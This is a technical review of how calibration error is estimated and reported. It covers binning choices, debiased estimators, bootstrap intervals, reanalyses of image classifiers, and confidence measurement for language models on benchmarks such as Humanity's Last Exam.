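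debiased squared error = Σₖ (nₖ/n) · [ (accₖ − confₖ)² − accₖ(1 − accₖ)/(nₖ − 1) ]

For example, suppose a bin of 20 predictions has a mean confidence of 0.8 and an accuracy of 0.7. The squared gap between them is 0.010 and the correction is 0.011, so noise could account for the whole gap. The corrected value can be negative, as it is here, because an estimator that is right on average for a calibrated model must sometimes fall below zero.

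Roelofs and colleagues propose a different method, the monotone sweep, which chooses the number of equal-mass bins from the data. It starts with two bins and adds one at a time until accuracy falls from one bin to the next higher-confidence bin, then reports the binned error for the previous number of bins. They expect accuracy to rise with confidence because, they argue, a model trained to maximise likelihood should have a rising calibration curve in the limit of infinite data. A fall is therefore probably noise and a sign that the bins are too small.

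On the simulated versions of the ten networks, both estimators had less bias than the usual binned error. The sweep did better, particularly on small samples, with an average absolute bias 31% below that of the debiased estimator with equal-mass bins. But when the team made the models perfectly calibrated, the debiased estimator had less bias than the sweep. In that case the ideal number of bins was four or fewer, and the sweep usually chose more.

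The first of these results somewhat favours the sweep, because the sweep assumes a monotone calibration curve and all the fitted curves were monotone. Roelofs and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of estimator depends on how well calibrated the analyst expects the model to be. They consider the difference between the two minor compared with the improvement that either makes over common practice.

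### How many bins to use

The best number of bins balances cancellation against noise. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, bound the two effects separately. They assume that the calibration curve changes by at most L|p − q| between any two confidences p and q. For M equal-width bins, the expected distance between binned ECE and true ECE is then at most

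(1 + L)/M + √(2M ln 2 / n)

The first term bounds the error from grouping different confidences together, and it shrinks as the bins narrow. The second bounds the error from using a finite sample, and it grows with the number of bins, M. Their sum is smallest when M is proportional to n^(1/3), where n is the sample size. With that choice, the sum shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as much data. The same rates hold for equal-mass bins.

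In their experiments, Futami and Fujisawa used n^(1/3) bins, rounded down, which gives 10 bins for 1,000 predictions and 21 for 10,000. But the bound depends on L, which analysts do not know. If L = 1, the bound for 10,000 predictions is smallest at about 49 bins, where it is 0.12. That is several times larger than many published ECEs, so it doesn't show that the estimate is accurate. The number of bins that minimises an upper bound may not minimise the actual error. For a perfectly calibrated model, for example, the noise floor grows with the square root of the number of bins, so a single bin would be best.

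Removing the noise bias allows more bins. For the debiased estimator behind their confidence interval, Sun and colleagues suggest making the number of bins proportional to n^(2/5) if the calibration curve satisfies the same kind of assumption and only the top answer's confidence is evaluated. With a constant of 1, this would be 16 bins for 1,000 predictions and 40 for 10,000.

### Why bootstrap intervals can mislead

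The bootstrap resamples the test set with replacement to measure how much the estimate varies. Sun and colleagues simulated three settings to check how often bootstrap intervals contain the true error. In the first, they drew 100 predictions with evenly spread confidences, and the log-odds of the real frequency were β times the log-odds of the confidence. The model was perfectly calibrated at β = 1 and increasingly overconfident as β fell to 0. They created 1,000 datasets for each of 21 values of β and computed 90% intervals with bins of width 0.05.

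The bootstrap intervals contained the true error much less than 90% of the time when that error was small. The team's own intervals had about the right coverage. Two other general methods, subsampling and the adaptive HulC, were also valid but gave wider intervals.

The problem arises partly because a bootstrap sample contains some predictions more than once. The debiased estimator leaves out the product of each error with itself, but when a prediction appears twice, the estimator multiplies its error by an identical copy. Resampling therefore restores the upward bias that the estimator removes, and the intervals are too high.

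The same pattern appears with real data, in a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease from brain scans and demographic information. The estimated root-mean-square error was 4.5%. The bootstrap interval ran from 3.0% to 11.3%, which suggests that the model is miscalibrated, while Sun and colleagues' interval ran from 0 to 8.3%, which does not rule out perfect calibration. Because the true error is unknown here, the example shows only that the choice of method can change the conclusion, and the reason to distrust the bootstrap comes from the simulations.

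### Calibration error and bad decisions

Knowing the truth also makes it possible to test whether a calibration measure identifies models that lead to bad decisions. In Rossellini and colleagues' simulation, an input X is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the event has probability

α(1 − 2X)² + (1 − α)X

where α is a random number between 0 and 1. They fitted a logistic regression to 500 cases and repeated this 100 times. A user then acted whenever the forecast was at least 0.35, losing 0.35 for each false alarm and 0.65 for each missed event. Since a logistic curve can only rise or only fall, it fits worse as α grows and the real curve bends into a U shape.

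In the extreme case α = 1, the event is certain at both ends of the range and impossible in the middle, and it happens a third of the time overall. The best logistic fit is almost flat, with forecasts close to 1/3. A constant forecast of 1/3 would be perfectly calibrated, so the fit's distance from calibration is close to zero. But if the forecasts vary slightly with X, their true ECE is about 0.26 and their cutoff calibration error about 0.13. A user whose forecasts all stay below 0.35 never acts and loses 0.22 on average, while someone who knew the real frequency at each forecast would lose only 0.10.

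Across the 100 runs, low true ECE and low cutoff error went with small avoidable losses, but a low distance from calibration did not. Rossellini and colleagues calculated all three measures from the known probabilities, so the simulation compares the measures themselves without the difficulty of estimating them from 500 cases.

### Tests of the rank-based and variational estimators

Chatterjee and Barber tested rankECE, which multiplies the errors of predictions with neighbouring confidences, on calibration curves of increasing difficulty. The first was a smooth quadratic, the second was the diagonal with ten narrow spikes that alternately raised and lowered the frequency by up to 0.3, and the third oscillated faster and faster as confidence rose. Over 100 repetitions, they compared rankECE and the ordinary binned estimator, with 10, n^(1/3), √n or n/20 bins, against the true squared error.

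RankECE approached the true value quickly on all three curves. The estimate with ten bins failed on the oscillating curve because errors cancelled within bins. With n/20 bins, each bin held about 20 predictions at any sample size, so the estimate stayed too high, as expected from the theorem on narrowing bins. The two intermediate bin counts eventually gave accurate estimates but needed much more data on the harder curves. The debiased estimator would have been a stronger competitor to RankECE, since it removes most of the noise that made the estimate with n/20 bins too high.

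Berta and colleagues tested V-ECE, the variational estimator based on recalibration, on more realistic curves. They took the curves from TabICLv2, a pretrained model for tabular data that had learned them from real data, and used test sets of 915 to 10,177 predictions. V-ECE's median estimate was 84% of the true absolute error on binary classifiers, but only 37% of the true squared error. To estimate the squared error, the method has to learn the size of each gap as well as its direction.

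For absolute error on binary classifiers, binned ECE with 15 equal-mass bins was about as accurate as the default V-ECE. V-ECE had a clear advantage for squared error, where it beat the debiased estimator, and on 168 classifiers with three or more classes. But estimators that fit and measure on the same data were better at ranking the eight binary models for each dataset by absolute error, possibly because an upward bias shared by all eight models does not change their order.

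### The assumed calibration curve

These results depend heavily on the true calibration curve assumed in the simulation. For example, a kernel density estimator, which smooths the outcomes instead of binning them, had worked well in its developers' own tests on simple synthetic data. When Roelofs and colleagues simulated perfectly calibrated models, it had the least bias of all the estimators they tried, but it had by far the most when they used curves fitted to real networks.

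The monotone sweep would have a similar problem on Chatterjee and Barber's spiky curve, where the true accuracy falls in places. The sweep would stop at a small number of bins and miss much of the error. But Chatterjee and Barber expect standard classifiers to have fairly regular calibration curves, so their hardest tests probably exaggerate the advantage of rankECE in ordinary use.

Fitting the curve to real data makes a simulation more relevant, but the results still depend on the curve. Berta and colleagues note that noise in their learned curves may make them rougher than the real ones, and that their binary results mostly concern small calibration errors because many of the classifiers were well calibrated. The regression curves fitted to the ten image networks may instead be smoother than the real ones. They have at most two parameters and can't swing up and down between neighbouring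 confidences, so a simulation based on them can't show how an estimator would perform if the real networks' curves did.

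## What happens when trained classifiers are measured again

Measuring real networks doesn't require an assumed calibration curve, but nobody knows their true calibration error. Researchers can still measure the same predictions in different ways. If two versions of ECE give 2% and 4%, at least one differs from the true ECE. The comparison doesn't show which is closer, and two measures that agree may share the same error.

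### The 15-bin results of 2017

Guo and colleagues set the standard practice by testing 19 combinations of network and dataset, covering photographs, news articles and film reviews. They measured ECE with 15 equal-width bins, and most of the networks had an ECE between 4% and 10%. They then recalibrated each network in six ways. One of these, temperature scaling, divides all of a network's scores by the same number, the temperature, which they chose to maximize likelihood on separate validation data. Temperature scaling leaves accuracy unchanged because the same answer still has the highest score.

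The table shows six of the 19 cases before and after temperature scaling, with the maximum calibration error (MCE) for the same bins.

| Network and data | Test cases | ECE before | ECE after | MCE before | MCE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 16.5% | 1.3% | 35.5% | 4.7% |
| LeNet-5, CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 4.9% | 2.0% | 10.3% | 5.2% |
| DenseNet-40, CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 10.4% | 1.2% | 21.5% | 19.4% |
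| ResNet-50, bird species | 2,897 | 9.2% | 1.9% | 30.1% | 9.1% |
| TreeLSTM, film reviews in five classes | 2,210 | 6.7% | 2.6% | 27.9% | 44.8% |
| Averaging network, Reuters news | 2,189 | 0.9% | 0.9% | 14.0% | 25.5% |

LeNet-5, a small network designed in 1998, misclassified 45% of the CIFAR-100 images. The 110-layer ResNet misclassified only 28% but had more than three times the ECE. The paper became famous for this contrast and for the finding that a single fitted number could remove most of the calibration error.

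Temperature scaling's reputation is based on its average calibration error. It had the lowest ECE of the six methods in 10 of the 19 cases, but it had the lowest MCE outright in only three. For the film reviews, ECE fell by more than half while MCE rose from 28% to 45%. A few predictions in one bin may explain that rise, so it isn't good evidence that temperature scaling did harm.

Some recalibrated ECE values are also close to the noise floor. For 2,897 test images and 15 bins, the earlier formula gives a floor of about 1.7% if √(p(1 − p)) averages 0.3. The bird classifier's ECE after temperature scaling was 1.85%, so a perfectly calibrated model could easily have scored the same.

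### Finer bins

In 2019, Kumar and colleagues tested whether 15 bins were enough to measure calibration error. They used VGG16, an image classifier with 64.3% accuracy on ImageNet. Of the 50,000 validation images, they used 20,000 to fit Platt scaling, 5,000 to choose the edges of equal-mass bins, and 25,000 to measure the calibration error. With 15 bins, the root-mean-square calibration error was about 0.02. With finer bins it was at least twice as high, and the increase was statistically significant.

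ECE also rose with the number of bins on ImageNet, whether the bins had equal mass or equal width. On CIFAR-10, the root-mean-square error rose similarly, but the results for ECE were inconclusive. The CIFAR-10 network was right 93.1% of the time and the measurement used only 8,000 images, so the calibration error was small and the error bars were large.

Kumar and colleagues concluded that earlier papers had reported errors that were too low, because binning can only lower the population error and finer bins therefore give a tighter lower bound. In a finite sample, however, finer bins also add noise. An uncorrected estimate of the squared error is too high by about Bv/n, where B is the number of bins, v is the average of p(1 − p) and n is the number of predictions. If v is 0.15, this is 0.00009 for 15 bins, less than a quarter of the measured squared error of 0.0004. With about 215 bins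 it would be 0.0013, enough to double the root-mean-square error even if the 15 bins had hidden no real error. If the error doubled with a few dozen bins, most of the increase would therefore be real, but with several hundred it could be mostly noise. The team used bootstrap intervals, which do not remove this bias.

The same paper tested the debiased estimator, which subtracts the noise. The team used 3,000 CIFAR-10 images to recalibrate a network and restrict the probability of each class to 10 or 100 values. They then treated the other 7,000 images as the whole population, drew 1,000 smaller samples from them, and compared each estimate with the error on all 7,000. The debiased estimates were much closer to that error than the ordinary ones, especially with small samples or 100 bins. This design gives a known error to compare against without assuming a calibration curve, but that error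 is only an estimate of the error on future images.

### Eight recalibration methods and 32 metrics

Nixon and colleagues studied how the choice of metric affects comparisons between recalibration methods. They recalibrated a wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 in eight ways and ranked the results with 32 metrics. The metrics covered every combination of five choices:

- equal-width or equal-mass bins
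- the top answer's probability or the probabilities of all classes
- all classes together or each class separately
- every probability or only those above 0.01
- absolute or squared gaps

The table compares the ranking by standard ECE with the ranking after a switch to equal-mass bins, with the other four choices unchanged. (Matrix and vector scaling extend Platt scaling to many classes.)

| Method | Rank with equal-width bins | Rank with equal-mass bins |
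|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 5 |
| Bootstrap histogram binning | 2 | 1 |
| Temperature scaling tuned to minimise ECE | 3 | 7 |
| Matrix scaling | 4 | 4 |
| Isotonic regression | 5 | 2 |
| Histogram binning for each class | 6 | 6 |
| Neural-network scaling | 7 | 3 |
| Vector scaling | 8 | 8 |

Temperature scaling ranked first under only four of the 32 metrics. All four used equal-width bins and measured the top prediction with all classes pooled, as standard ECE does. Six of the eight methods ranked first under at least one metric. In a metric that used equal-width bins and measured each class separately, changing only the gaps from absolute to squared moved per-class histogram binning from first to last.

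Two metrics can rank methods differently without either being wrong if they measure different quantities. For example, a method can have a lower error in the top answer but a higher error across all classes. But the two columns in the table both estimate the true ECE of the top answer, so at most one of the rankings can be right. The experiment used a single network, and the published ranks have no error bars. Methods whose errors differ by a few tenths of a percentage point could swap places by chance.

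A recalibration method can also score better when it uses the same binning scheme as the metric that evaluates it. On ImageNet, Nixon and colleagues chose the temperature to minimise each of many calibration metrics, then measured the resulting ECE, which uses equal-width bins. The ECE averaged 3.2% when the minimised metric also used equal-width bins and 4.8% when it used equal-mass bins.

They found a similar problem with histogram binning, which cut the ECE on ImageNet from 6.7% to 1.5%. When they measured each class separately, the error fell only from 22.4% to 18.1%. They took this as evidence that ECE makes histogram binning look better than it is. But the ImageNet validation set has only 50 images per class, and spreading 50 predictions over 15 bins can produce a noise floor above 10%. Much of the remaining 18.1% may therefore be noise.

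They recommended equal-mass bins because the ranking of recalibration methods then depended less on the number of bins. Between 10 and 50 bins, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.59 with equal-mass bins and 0.37 with equal-width bins. But equal-width bins did better in some tests. When the team ranked ten CIFAR-10 models of the same design, the average correlation between metrics was 0.51 with equal-mass bins and 0.58 with equal-width bins. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the correlations were 0.12 and 0.16, so the metrics barely agreed on which models were better calibrated.

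### A fitted reference

Roelofs and colleagues tested which metrics can be used to identify the best recalibration method. As a substitute for the true calibration error, they fitted smooth curves to the data, as in their simulations, and calculated a reference error from the curves. For each of ten image networks, they recorded which of three methods (histogram binning, isotonic regression or temperature scaling) had the lowest reference error, then checked whether they would have chosen the same method using other metrics.

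Ordinary binned ECE agreed with the reference for three of the ten networks, and the paper's own monotone sweep agreed for seven. Choosing at random among the three methods would agree for 3.3 networks on average, so binned ECE did no better than chance. Random choices would agree for seven or more only about 2% of the time. However, the ten networks share three image collections and four designs, so they are not independent trials. Neither measure agreed with the reference on either of the two ImageNet networks.

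The reference is itself a model, and its monotone curves may favour the sweep, as they did in the simulations. The count of matches also weights every wrong choice equally, even when the chosen recalibration method has nearly the same error as the best one. Still, the test supports Roelofs and colleagues' warning that biased estimates may have affected the conclusions of earlier papers, including Guo and colleagues'.

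### Conclusions that survive a change of metric

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that several newer families of image classifiers were both more accurate and better calibrated than the networks of 2017. Many researchers had believed since 2017 that neural networks were becoming more accurate but less well calibrated. The paper tested 180 classifiers from 16 families, and its main measure was ECE with 100 equal-mass bins on 40,000 ImageNet images. Vision Transformers, which adapt a design first developed for language, were among the best.

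The team repeated the analysis with different numbers and types of bins, with squared gaps, and with all classes instead of only the top answer. The ranking of individual models sometimes changed, but the set of models that no other model beat on both calibration and accuracy rarely did. The differences between model families were also similar under the Brier score and the likelihood, which need no bins, even after the team removed the part of these scores that accuracy could predict.

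Some of this stability is built into the criterion. Accuracy does not depend on the bins, so the most accurate model always stays in the unbeaten set, whatever its ECE. The agreement between families is stronger evidence, because it also holds for measures that work differently from ECE.

Within the BiT family, however, the trend depended on the number of bins. These models are ResNets of various sizes, trained on different amounts of data. After temperature scaling, their ECE plotted against classification error lay close to a straight line, which rose or fell depending on the number of bins. Minderer and colleagues attributed the reversal to noise, which depends on accuracy. The outcomes have a variance of 0.24 in a bin where 60% of answers are right, and 0.09 in a bin where 90% are right. Noise therefore adds more to the ECE of less accurate models, and with enough bins they appear to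 be worse calibrated.

The same noise makes small differences between good models hard to interpret. In one comparison of two Vision Transformers, the larger model had an ECE of 0.017 and the smaller one 0.010. With 100 bins and 40,000 images, the noise floor is about 0.010 if √(p(1 − p)) averages 0.25. A perfectly calibrated model would therefore have about the same ECE as the smaller model.

Minderer and colleagues also asked whether such differences matter to a user who can reject low-confidence predictions at a fixed cost, for example by sending a scan to a doctor. They compared two BiT models, one with a classification error 8 percentage points lower and the other with an ECE 0.9 points lower. The more accurate model had the lower total cost unless the user rejected more than about 70% of its predictions. Other costs could give a different result, but here the user would gain little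 from knowing the ECE more precisely.

ECE can also mislead when the test images change instead of the metric. It usually rises when images are blurred or pixelated, but one model family, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, seemed to become better calibrated. These models were underconfident on ordinary images, and corrupted images push models towards overconfidence, so the two errors offset each other. After temperature scaling on ordinary images, the family's ECE rose with corruption, as it did for the other families.

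Chidambaram and colleagues found that logit-smoothed ECE nearly matched binned ECE on pretrained image classifiers. They also varied the number of bins. Binned ECE swung up and down as the number changed for an artificial model with one confidence just above 0.5 and another just below it, but for the image classifiers it changed smoothly and stayed close to smooth ECE. The type and amount of added noise had little effect on logit-smoothed ECE.

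This seems to conflict with Kumar and colleagues' finding that finer bins doubled the measured error. A likely explanation is that they measured a recalibrated network. A network that is overconfident almost everywhere has few errors of opposite sign to cancel, so most measures give similar values. Recalibration removes the general overconfidence and leaves smaller errors in both directions, which can cancel within wide bins and are harder to separate from noise. This would also explain the large disagreements found by Nixon and colleagues and by Roelofs and colleagues, who also compared recalibrated networks.

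### Recent measurements on real data

Studies from 2025 and 2026 focus more on what a finite dataset can establish about a real model. In Sun and colleagues' brain-scan example, the choice of interval determined whether the model looked miscalibrated.

Ciosek and colleagues calculate an upper bound on the true ECE of a classifier with slightly noisy scores, so they don't have to choose between estimates. But their bound needs far more data than the experiments above had.

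An uncertainty of about 0.02 required 10 million examples. Scaled from that figure, the uncertainty with the 25,000 images Kumar and colleagues used would be about 0.15, far too wide to tell whether the error was 0.02 or 0.04. Reducing the uncertainty to 0.01 would take about 80 million images.

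## How binned metrics are used for language models and in medicine

An image classifier outputs a probability with every answer, but a language model outputs text. Before computing a calibration error, an analyst therefore has to decide which number to use as the model's confidence and how to judge whether an answer is right. These decisions can change the result far more than the choice of bins does.

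### Where a language model's confidence comes from

A language model writes its answer in short pieces of text called tokens, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the analyst can use the probability of the token A, B, C or D. For a longer answer, multiplying the probabilities of its T tokens gives the probability of the whole answer y to the question x:

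p(y | x) = Πₜ p(yₜ | x and the tokens before yₜ), for t from 1 to T

This product shrinks as answers get longer, so some analysts take its T-th root. If an answer has 20 tokens with a probability of 0.95 each, the product is 0.36 and the root is 0.95. Neither is necessarily the probability that the answer is right. For example, a model may divide its probability among many wordings of the same correct answer.

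The analyst can instead ask the model how sure it is. The model may state a percentage, or it may label its own answer "true" or "false", and the confidence is then P(True) / (P(True) + P(False)). *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) argues that stated percentages should be evaluated separately, because users and other programs usually see only the text. A model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while its stated percentages are not, or the reverse.

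An analyst can also measure a model's confidence by how often its repeated answers agree. The analyst asks the same question, say, 16 times, and a second language model groups the answers by meaning. If 12 of them mean the same thing, that answer gets a confidence of 0.75. But agreement only shows consistency, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time gets a confidence of 1.

Using the most common answer's share of attempts as the model's confidence also introduces an upward bias. If a model gives each of two answers half the time, the more common answer in ten attempts has an average share of 0.62. In *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) avoid this bias by choosing the answer from one set of attempts and measuring its share in another, which gives an average of 0.5 in this example. They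 tested five commercial models on three sets of open-ended questions. In most of the 15 combinations, the share measured this way had a lower binned ECE than the confidence percentage the model stated.

In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) compared all three approaches on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model, using 1,500 short factual questions. The root-mean-square calibration error was 0.778 for stated percentages, 0.700 for the true-or-false method and 0.251 for agreement among 16 answers. A model's calibration error therefore means little unless the analyst also names the type of confidence.

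### Deciding whether an answer is right

Some tasks have an automatic check, such as running a program or verifying a formal proof. For open-ended questions, analysts often ask another language model to compare the answer with a reference answer. Mistakes by this judge or in the reference answers affect the measured calibration error. If the reference is wrong for 10% of questions, a model that is certain of every answer and always right has a measured accuracy of 90% and a calibration error of at least 10%.

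This matters for difficult benchmarks, whose answers few people can check. *HLE-Verified* (2026) revises the questions of one such benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, and measures how the exam's flaws bias accuracy and calibration. The paper cites a 2025 analysis by the research organisation FutureHouse, which concluded that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong.

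### Calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of expert-level questions in dozens of academic subjects. The test now has 2,500 questions, and its results include both accuracy and a calibration error. The prompt requires an explanation, an exact answer and a "confidence score between 0% and 100%" for that answer.

The judge, a second model called o3-mini, extracts the answer and the confidence and decides whether the answer matches the reference. In the version of *Humanity's Last Exam* in Inspect Evals, an open collection of AI tests, the judge's instructions require it to enter a confidence of 100 if the response contains none, so a model that declines to answer counts as completely certain and wrong. If 5% of responses were like this and filled their own bins, they would add 0.05 × 1² to the squared error, enough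 on their own to produce a root-mean-square error of 22%.

The leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page uses a root-mean-square calibration error, computed with code by Hendrycks and others at its default settings. *AugMix* (2019), an earlier paper from the same group, describes the group's usual rule, which is to sort predictions by confidence and put 100 in each bin. This gives 25 equal-mass bins for 2,500 questions. *TCSAlgBench*, which has far fewer problems, follows the exam's method but sets the bin size to 40. Researchers disagree about how the exam's metric is computed, as Matta and colleagues describe it as using 20 equal-width bins.

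A perfectly calibrated model would have a calibration error of up to about 5% with 100 predictions in each bin, and up to about 8% with 40, however many questions the test contains. On the exam, noise adds less than half a percentage point to an error of 39%, but the noise would become a problem if models' errors fell below about 10%.

### Why low accuracy dominates the result

When the exam first appeared, most models had calibration errors above 70%. A few months later, OpenAI's o3 had an error of 34%. In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked whether o3's confidences had become more informative. They compared each model's error with the error it would have if its confidences were random numbers between 0 and 100.

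| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Calibration error | Error with random confidences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 34% | 36% |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 57% | 39% |
| o3-mini | 13.4% | 96% | 80% | 42% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 83% | 45% |

The error of o3 was not significantly better than that of random confidences, and the other three models did much worse. Random confidences do well here because they average 50%, which is closer to these low accuracies than 77% or 96%. The confidences of o3 were also spread almost evenly from 0 to 100 and were not strongly related to its accuracy.

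The root-mean-square error has two parts:

(calibration error)² = (mean confidence − accuracy)² + variance of the signed gaps across bins

The first part depends only on the model's average confidence and its overall accuracy. For o1, these differ by 85 percentage points, which accounts for nearly all of the error. If a model gets 8% of questions right, accuracy is close to zero in most bins, so each bin's gap is roughly its mean confidence. The simplest way to lower the error is for the model to state lower confidence, whether or not that helps anyone identify the right answers.

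By this formula, the error can't be smaller than the overall difference. But for o1, o3-mini and o4-mini, the published error is 2 or 3 points smaller, which is more than rounding can explain. Leaving one bin of 100 predictions out of the sum would lower the error by about that amount.

ECE with absolute gaps behaves similarly. As shown earlier, it is never less than the overall difference between confidence and accuracy, and it equals that difference when every bin's gap has the same sign. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) reports an example from an independent test of the published model Laya. Mean confidence was 0.553, accuracy was 0.767, and every occupied bin was underconfident. The ECE was 0.214 with 10, 15 or 20 equal-width bins, and also with equal-mass bins. The agreement between binning schemes therefore showed only that the gaps all had the same sign.

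The developers had published almost the same ECE, 0.213, but presented it as overconfidence. The direction of the miscalibration matters when a system passes low-confidence cases to a person, because underconfidence creates unnecessary work and overconfidence lets errors through.

The exam's calibration error is not a sign of how often a model makes things up, although some people also treat it as one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows this with two extreme examples. A model that answers every question wrongly with 0% confidence has a calibration error of 0, and one that answers every question correctly with 0% confidence has an error of 100%.

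### What happens as accuracy rises

Suppose a model outputs a confidence of 94% for every answer. If 8% of its answers are correct, its calibration error is 86%. If later versions reach 55% accuracy with the same constant confidence, the error falls to 39%, even though the confidences still don't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

This is close to what the leaderboard shows for its most accurate model. The table lists selected results from late November 2026. The last column is the confidence that would produce the same error if the model stated it for every question.

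| Position | Accuracy | Calibration error | Constant confidence with the same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% | 39% | 94% |
| 2 | 46.5% | 20% | 67% |
| 3 | 46.4% | 51% | 97% |
| 6 | 44.3% | 38% | 82% |
| 55 | 2.7% | 89% | 92% |

These figures don't show that any of the models gives constant confidences, but they don't rule it out either. A fall from above 80% to 39% is therefore not by itself evidence that models have learned to recognise their mistakes.

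The second and third models have almost the same accuracy but very different calibration errors, so accuracy can't explain the difference. The second model's error of 20% means that its average confidence was at most about 67%, well below near-certainty. This is an improvement for users who take its stated confidence at face value. The error doesn't show whether the model was more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

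The leaderboard gives a 95% interval for each accuracy, usually about ±2 points near the top, but gives no interval for the calibration errors. It lists no calibration error for some newer entries, including the fourth-placed model.

A model that is always certain can have a low calibration error on easy questions. Han and colleagues ran the same test on GSM8K, a set of simple mathematics problems that these models almost always solve. The older models, o1 and o3-mini, tended to state 100% confidence for every answer, were right about 96% of the time, and had calibration errors of 4%. They had stated their confidence in much the same way on the exam, where their errors were 83% and 80%. The more hesitant o3 was right 97% of the time on GSM8K with a mean confidence of 84%, and its error was 24%.

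### Confidences that barely vary

*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* examines this loss of variety in 685,000 responses from up to 20 openly available models to questions from seven science and mathematics datasets. When asked to choose a letter, many models trained to follow instructions put nearly all their probability on one option, on hard and easy questions alike. When asked for a percentage, models used only a few values, mostly high ones. Among the instruction-trained models, accuracy did not rise with the stated percentage.

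Such confidences still get a low ECE if they are close to the model's overall accuracy. The paper therefore accompanies every ECE with a calibration plot shaded to show how many predictions each bin contains.

But DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, which compare several options in their written reasoning, kept a range of token probabilities and were calibrated about as well as their base models, or better. Of the methods the paper tried on long answers, only agreement between repeated answers was well calibrated.

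The number of responses makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The models answered each prompt ten times, but ten answers to the same question are not independent. Each dataset contributed only 250 questions, and an accuracy measured on 250 independent questions has a margin of error of up to 6 percentage points.

A model that states nearly the same confidence every time can have a low or high calibration error, depending on how hard the test is. Matta and colleagues also criticise the metric because a constant forecast can score well, but in their own experiment, a model that nearly always stated a confidence close to 100% had a large error of 0.778 on difficult factual questions.

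Constant certainty did pass another of their tests, which used two-step questions, such as identifying a person and then finding that person's birthplace. Once the model has the answer to the first step, its chance of finishing the question correctly can't be lower than its chance of answering the whole question correctly. Confidence based on agreement among 16 attempts broke this rule on 31% of questions, though some of those violations may be noise because 16 is a small sample. Stated percentages broke it on only 4.9%, mostly because nearly all of them were close to 100%.

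### Dependence on the mix of questions

Calibration error depends on the test questions as well as the model. Suppose the earlier model, which gives a confidence of 0.7 to two groups of questions, gets 90% of the easy group and 50% of the hard group right. If the test contains equal numbers of both, the ECE is 0. If 80% of the questions are hard, the same model's accuracy falls to 58% and its ECE rises to 0.12.

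Matta and colleagues make this point by considering only the questions that a model answers wrongly, for which any confidence above zero is too high. This example proves little about the model, since nobody could know in advance which questions it would get wrong. The argument also applies to groups defined by topic or difficulty, which are a fairer test.

Humanity's Last Exam accepted a question for review only if several leading models failed it or, for multiple-choice questions, did no better than chance. A model that is calibrated on all the questions experts might ask will probably look overconfident on the ones that similar models got wrong. The exam's high calibration errors are real for these questions, but they are likely to exaggerate the overconfidence a user would meet in ordinary work.

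The mix of questions also changes over time. HLE-Rolling, a version from September 2026, corrects faulty questions and replaces some easy ones with harder ones. The corrections should lower an overconfident model's measured calibration error, while the harder questions should raise it, so results on HLE-Rolling are not directly comparable with those on earlier versions.

### Rewording the question or the answer

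The wording of a prompt can change a model's stated confidence. When Han and colleagues asked o3 to explain its confidence as well as its answer, it did not explain its confidence, but it stopped reporting low confidence on the easy mathematics problems. Its mean confidence rose from 84% to 90% and its calibration error fell from 24% to 9%, while its accuracy barely changed.

Matta and colleagues asked about 1,500 facts, wording each question in two equivalent ways. Confidence based on agreement among repeated answers changed by 0.163 on average between wordings. Part of this change would occur without rewording. If a model gives an answer half the time, the share of attempts giving that answer differs by 0.14 on average between two sets of 16 attempts at the same question. The model's stated confidence changed by only 0.025, but it was nearly always close to 100%, so it had little room to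 change.

In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test with ten ways of obtaining confidence, eleven language models and four sets of factual questions. They left out methods based on agreement. Most of the others gave similar confidences when the prompt changed but the answer's meaning did not, which fits the small change that Matta and colleagues found for stated percentages. But most methods also gave similar confidences to answers with different meanings, which was the more serious weakness.

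Their simulation shows that calibration error can be low even when confidence ignores the answer. It has 100,000 questions with ten answers each. Every question has its own probability of a correct answer, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The confidence in each answer equals the question's probability, whether that answer is right or wrong. The ECE is 0.01 and the Brier score is 0.17. A right answer has a higher confidence than a wrong one 83% of the time, because right answers more often come from easy questions.

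A user could use such a confidence to decide which questions to send to an expert, but it would not help them choose between two different answers to the same question.

### Who reports calibration

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense accept that ECE is biased and depends on the choice of bins, but they want every benchmark to report a calibration score next to its main result. They argue that developers improve what they measure. Most benchmarks already record whether each answer is right, so also recording the model's confidence in it is usually easy.

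They looked for calibration results in the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found none. They describe this as an illustration and may have missed isolated cases. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 did include calibration results. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the model's ECE was 0.007 before the training that turned it into an assistant and 0.074 afterwards.

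A useful report would also give the number of questions, the bins and a confidence interval. With 2,500 questions and 15 equal-mass bins, a perfectly calibrated model would still have an ECE of about 2.5% because of sampling noise. If a developer reported an ECE of 3% without these details, readers couldn't tell whether the model was miscalibrated.

Even when reported carefully, standard calibration metrics do not detect some risks. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that these include models acting as autonomous agents and taking actions to which they assign very low probabilities.

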